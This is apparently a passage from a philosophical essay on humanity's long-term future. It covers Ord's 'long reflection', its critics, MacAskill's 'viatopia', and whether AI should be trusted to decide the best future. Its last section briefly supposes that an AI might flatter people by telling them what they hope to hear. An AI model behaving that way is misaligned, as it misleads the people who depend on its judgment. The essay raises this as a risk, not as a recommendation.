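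Nobody inside Celestia's world wants to leave, so she needs no army to keep it going. To them, this kind of lock-in would look like agreement. A familiar community could produce the same lock-in by designing children who love Leeds and never wonder about the rest of the universe. One safeguard against both would be to leave some people outside the persuader's influence, let them visit, and take their complaints seriously.

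### A long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe to a low level and keep it there, then spend a long time working out what it wants before taking steps it can't reverse. Estimates of how long this reflection would take vary widely. Ord wrote of centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested a million.

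A long reflection would favour the familiar ideal while it lasted, because it would postpone steps that might lock in the future. Ord's examples of such steps include genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt a wide range of new bodies. Teresa might have to wait centuries for her magnetic sense, and her descendants would live familiar lives until the reflection ended.

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, thinks a long reflection might never end. He points out that many small choices add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war, and would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small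 group could keep it going for ever.

Others doubt that reflection would work even if people could arrange it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) argues that removing the risks might itself require irreversible decisions, which the reflection is meant to postpone. He also doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This seems plausible, since people learn a lot about what they value by trying things.

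Ord calls part of Hanson's criticism a straw man, because he would delay only a few radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and would not ban all change. Philosophy, politics, religion and civil society would carry on as untidily as they have for the last three thousand years, and he is wary of giving the process a formal structure because that might trap it. This answers the complaint about a static world fairly well, but it does less to answer the complaint about government. Somebody would still have to stop every company and country from building superintelligence for perhaps thousands of years, and whoever did this would be well placed to reach lock-in escape velocity.

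Dai thinks the name "long reflection" hides the main difficulty, which is that people lack more than time. In his view, they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising it, they chase status, and a flattering or clever argument can easily mislead them. He proposes a "Long Self-Correction" before anyone builds extremely powerful technology. He thinks humans have somehow made moral progress over a very long period, and he hopes they might continue if nobody gains the power to derail it. Ord sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but he would make the world safe first and then reflect, while Dai doubts that it could be safe before people had corrected most of their flaws.

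Dai's diagnosis weakens the case for deciding quickly, but also the case for waiting, since flawed people may reflect for a thousand years and still get the wrong answer. Past progress is some reason for hope, but another of his commenters thinks much of it happened because machines made decency easier and television rewarded people for looking kind, and points to the treatment of farm animals as a sign that people's underlying values have changed little. If that is right, centuries more discussion would not be enough.

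### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill's more general proposal is "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in such a society the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Viatopia might take the form of a long reflection. He thinks committing today to any particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake.

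The idea resembles the advice to get a good education before choosing a career. A utopian instead picks the destination now, and past utopias have mostly looked awful to later generations. At the other extreme, people could fix the most urgent problem and then the next one, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, but that works poorly when many large problems arrive together. Someone who wants to cure Alan's heart disease has reason to speed up AI, while someone who fears losing control of AI has reason to slow it down. People need some view of where they want to end up to choose between speeding up and slowing down.

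Viatopia is a better guide to the choice between optimised and familiar lives than either ideal is. Teresa could keep her choir and Ruth could try a new emotion, while nobody committed the galaxy to any one use. Much of what viatopia requires, such as peace and knowledge, is useful for nearly any aim, just as health is useful to nearly anyone.

Some of the requirements for a viatopia conflict. It needs to be stable enough that a dictator can't easily overturn it, but that stability would also make it hard to change if its founders had designed it badly. It also has to exclude some views, because people can't keep deliberating if a group that wants to take over the universe immediately gets its way. Nor does the idea specify when deliberation should end. If the people in a viatopia never agree, they will go on living more or less familiar lives by default.

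In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill applies the idea of lock-in escape velocity to reflection. He suggests that a viatopia could start with a short period of reflection that leads to a longer one. Ten years without irreversible decisions might be enough to agree on the next twenty. This is easier to imagine than a treaty for ten thousand years, and an agreement that expires gives people a regular chance to object. But a government that wanted to keep power could use the same extensions, so it would matter a great deal who had to agree to each one.

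### Letting AI work it out

People could shorten the wait by asking AI to work out the best future for them. *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, a short blog post, treats this as the default plan. People keep responding to one another's utopias without changing their minds, so handing over the question might be the only realistic option. But it also feels cowardly, and if we want our descendants to keep facing hard problems, it is odd to start by giving the hardest one to AI. The post then imagines those descendants laughing at anyone who hesitated.

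The worry about courage is not very strong. Few people would refuse a cure for cancer because a machine had found it, and choosing our future unaided isn't worth ending up with a terrible one. A better reason to hesitate is that the question may not have a single answer for a machine to find. As Carlsmith argued about idealised values, the same person may reach different conclusions by reflecting in different ways. One of Dai's commenters asks whether an enquiring mind should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since whatever it learns first will affect how it understands the rest. More intelligence doesn't obviously remove this problem, so whoever sets up the AI's enquiry might determine its result without meaning to.

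Dai does not expect things to turn out well merely because an AI sincerely helps people think or does their thinking for them. People who are bad at philosophy would struggle to tell whether its conclusions were right, and people who are easy to flatter might reward it for telling them what they hoped to hear. One of his commenters adds that moral progress has come from many people with different blind spots correcting one another, and that a few AI systems that think alike could crowd those people out.

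These arguments count most strongly against letting an AI give the final answer. They are much weaker against using AI as Ord suggests, as narrower and safer tools like the theorem provers mathematicians use now. An AI could find the flaw in an argument for hedonium, which people could check by reading, or describe a way of life nobody had thought of, which they could check by trying it. They can't check a verdict about the whole future in either way.

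People could partly check an answer by putting the question to several AIs that different groups had trained separately, for example some on the Vatican's documents and others on Bentham. If the AIs all reached the same conclusion, and could explain it to people who had initially disagreed, that would be evidence for it. If they didn't, people would learn how much the answer depends on the starting point. The test would be of little use if all the systems had learned from much the same text.
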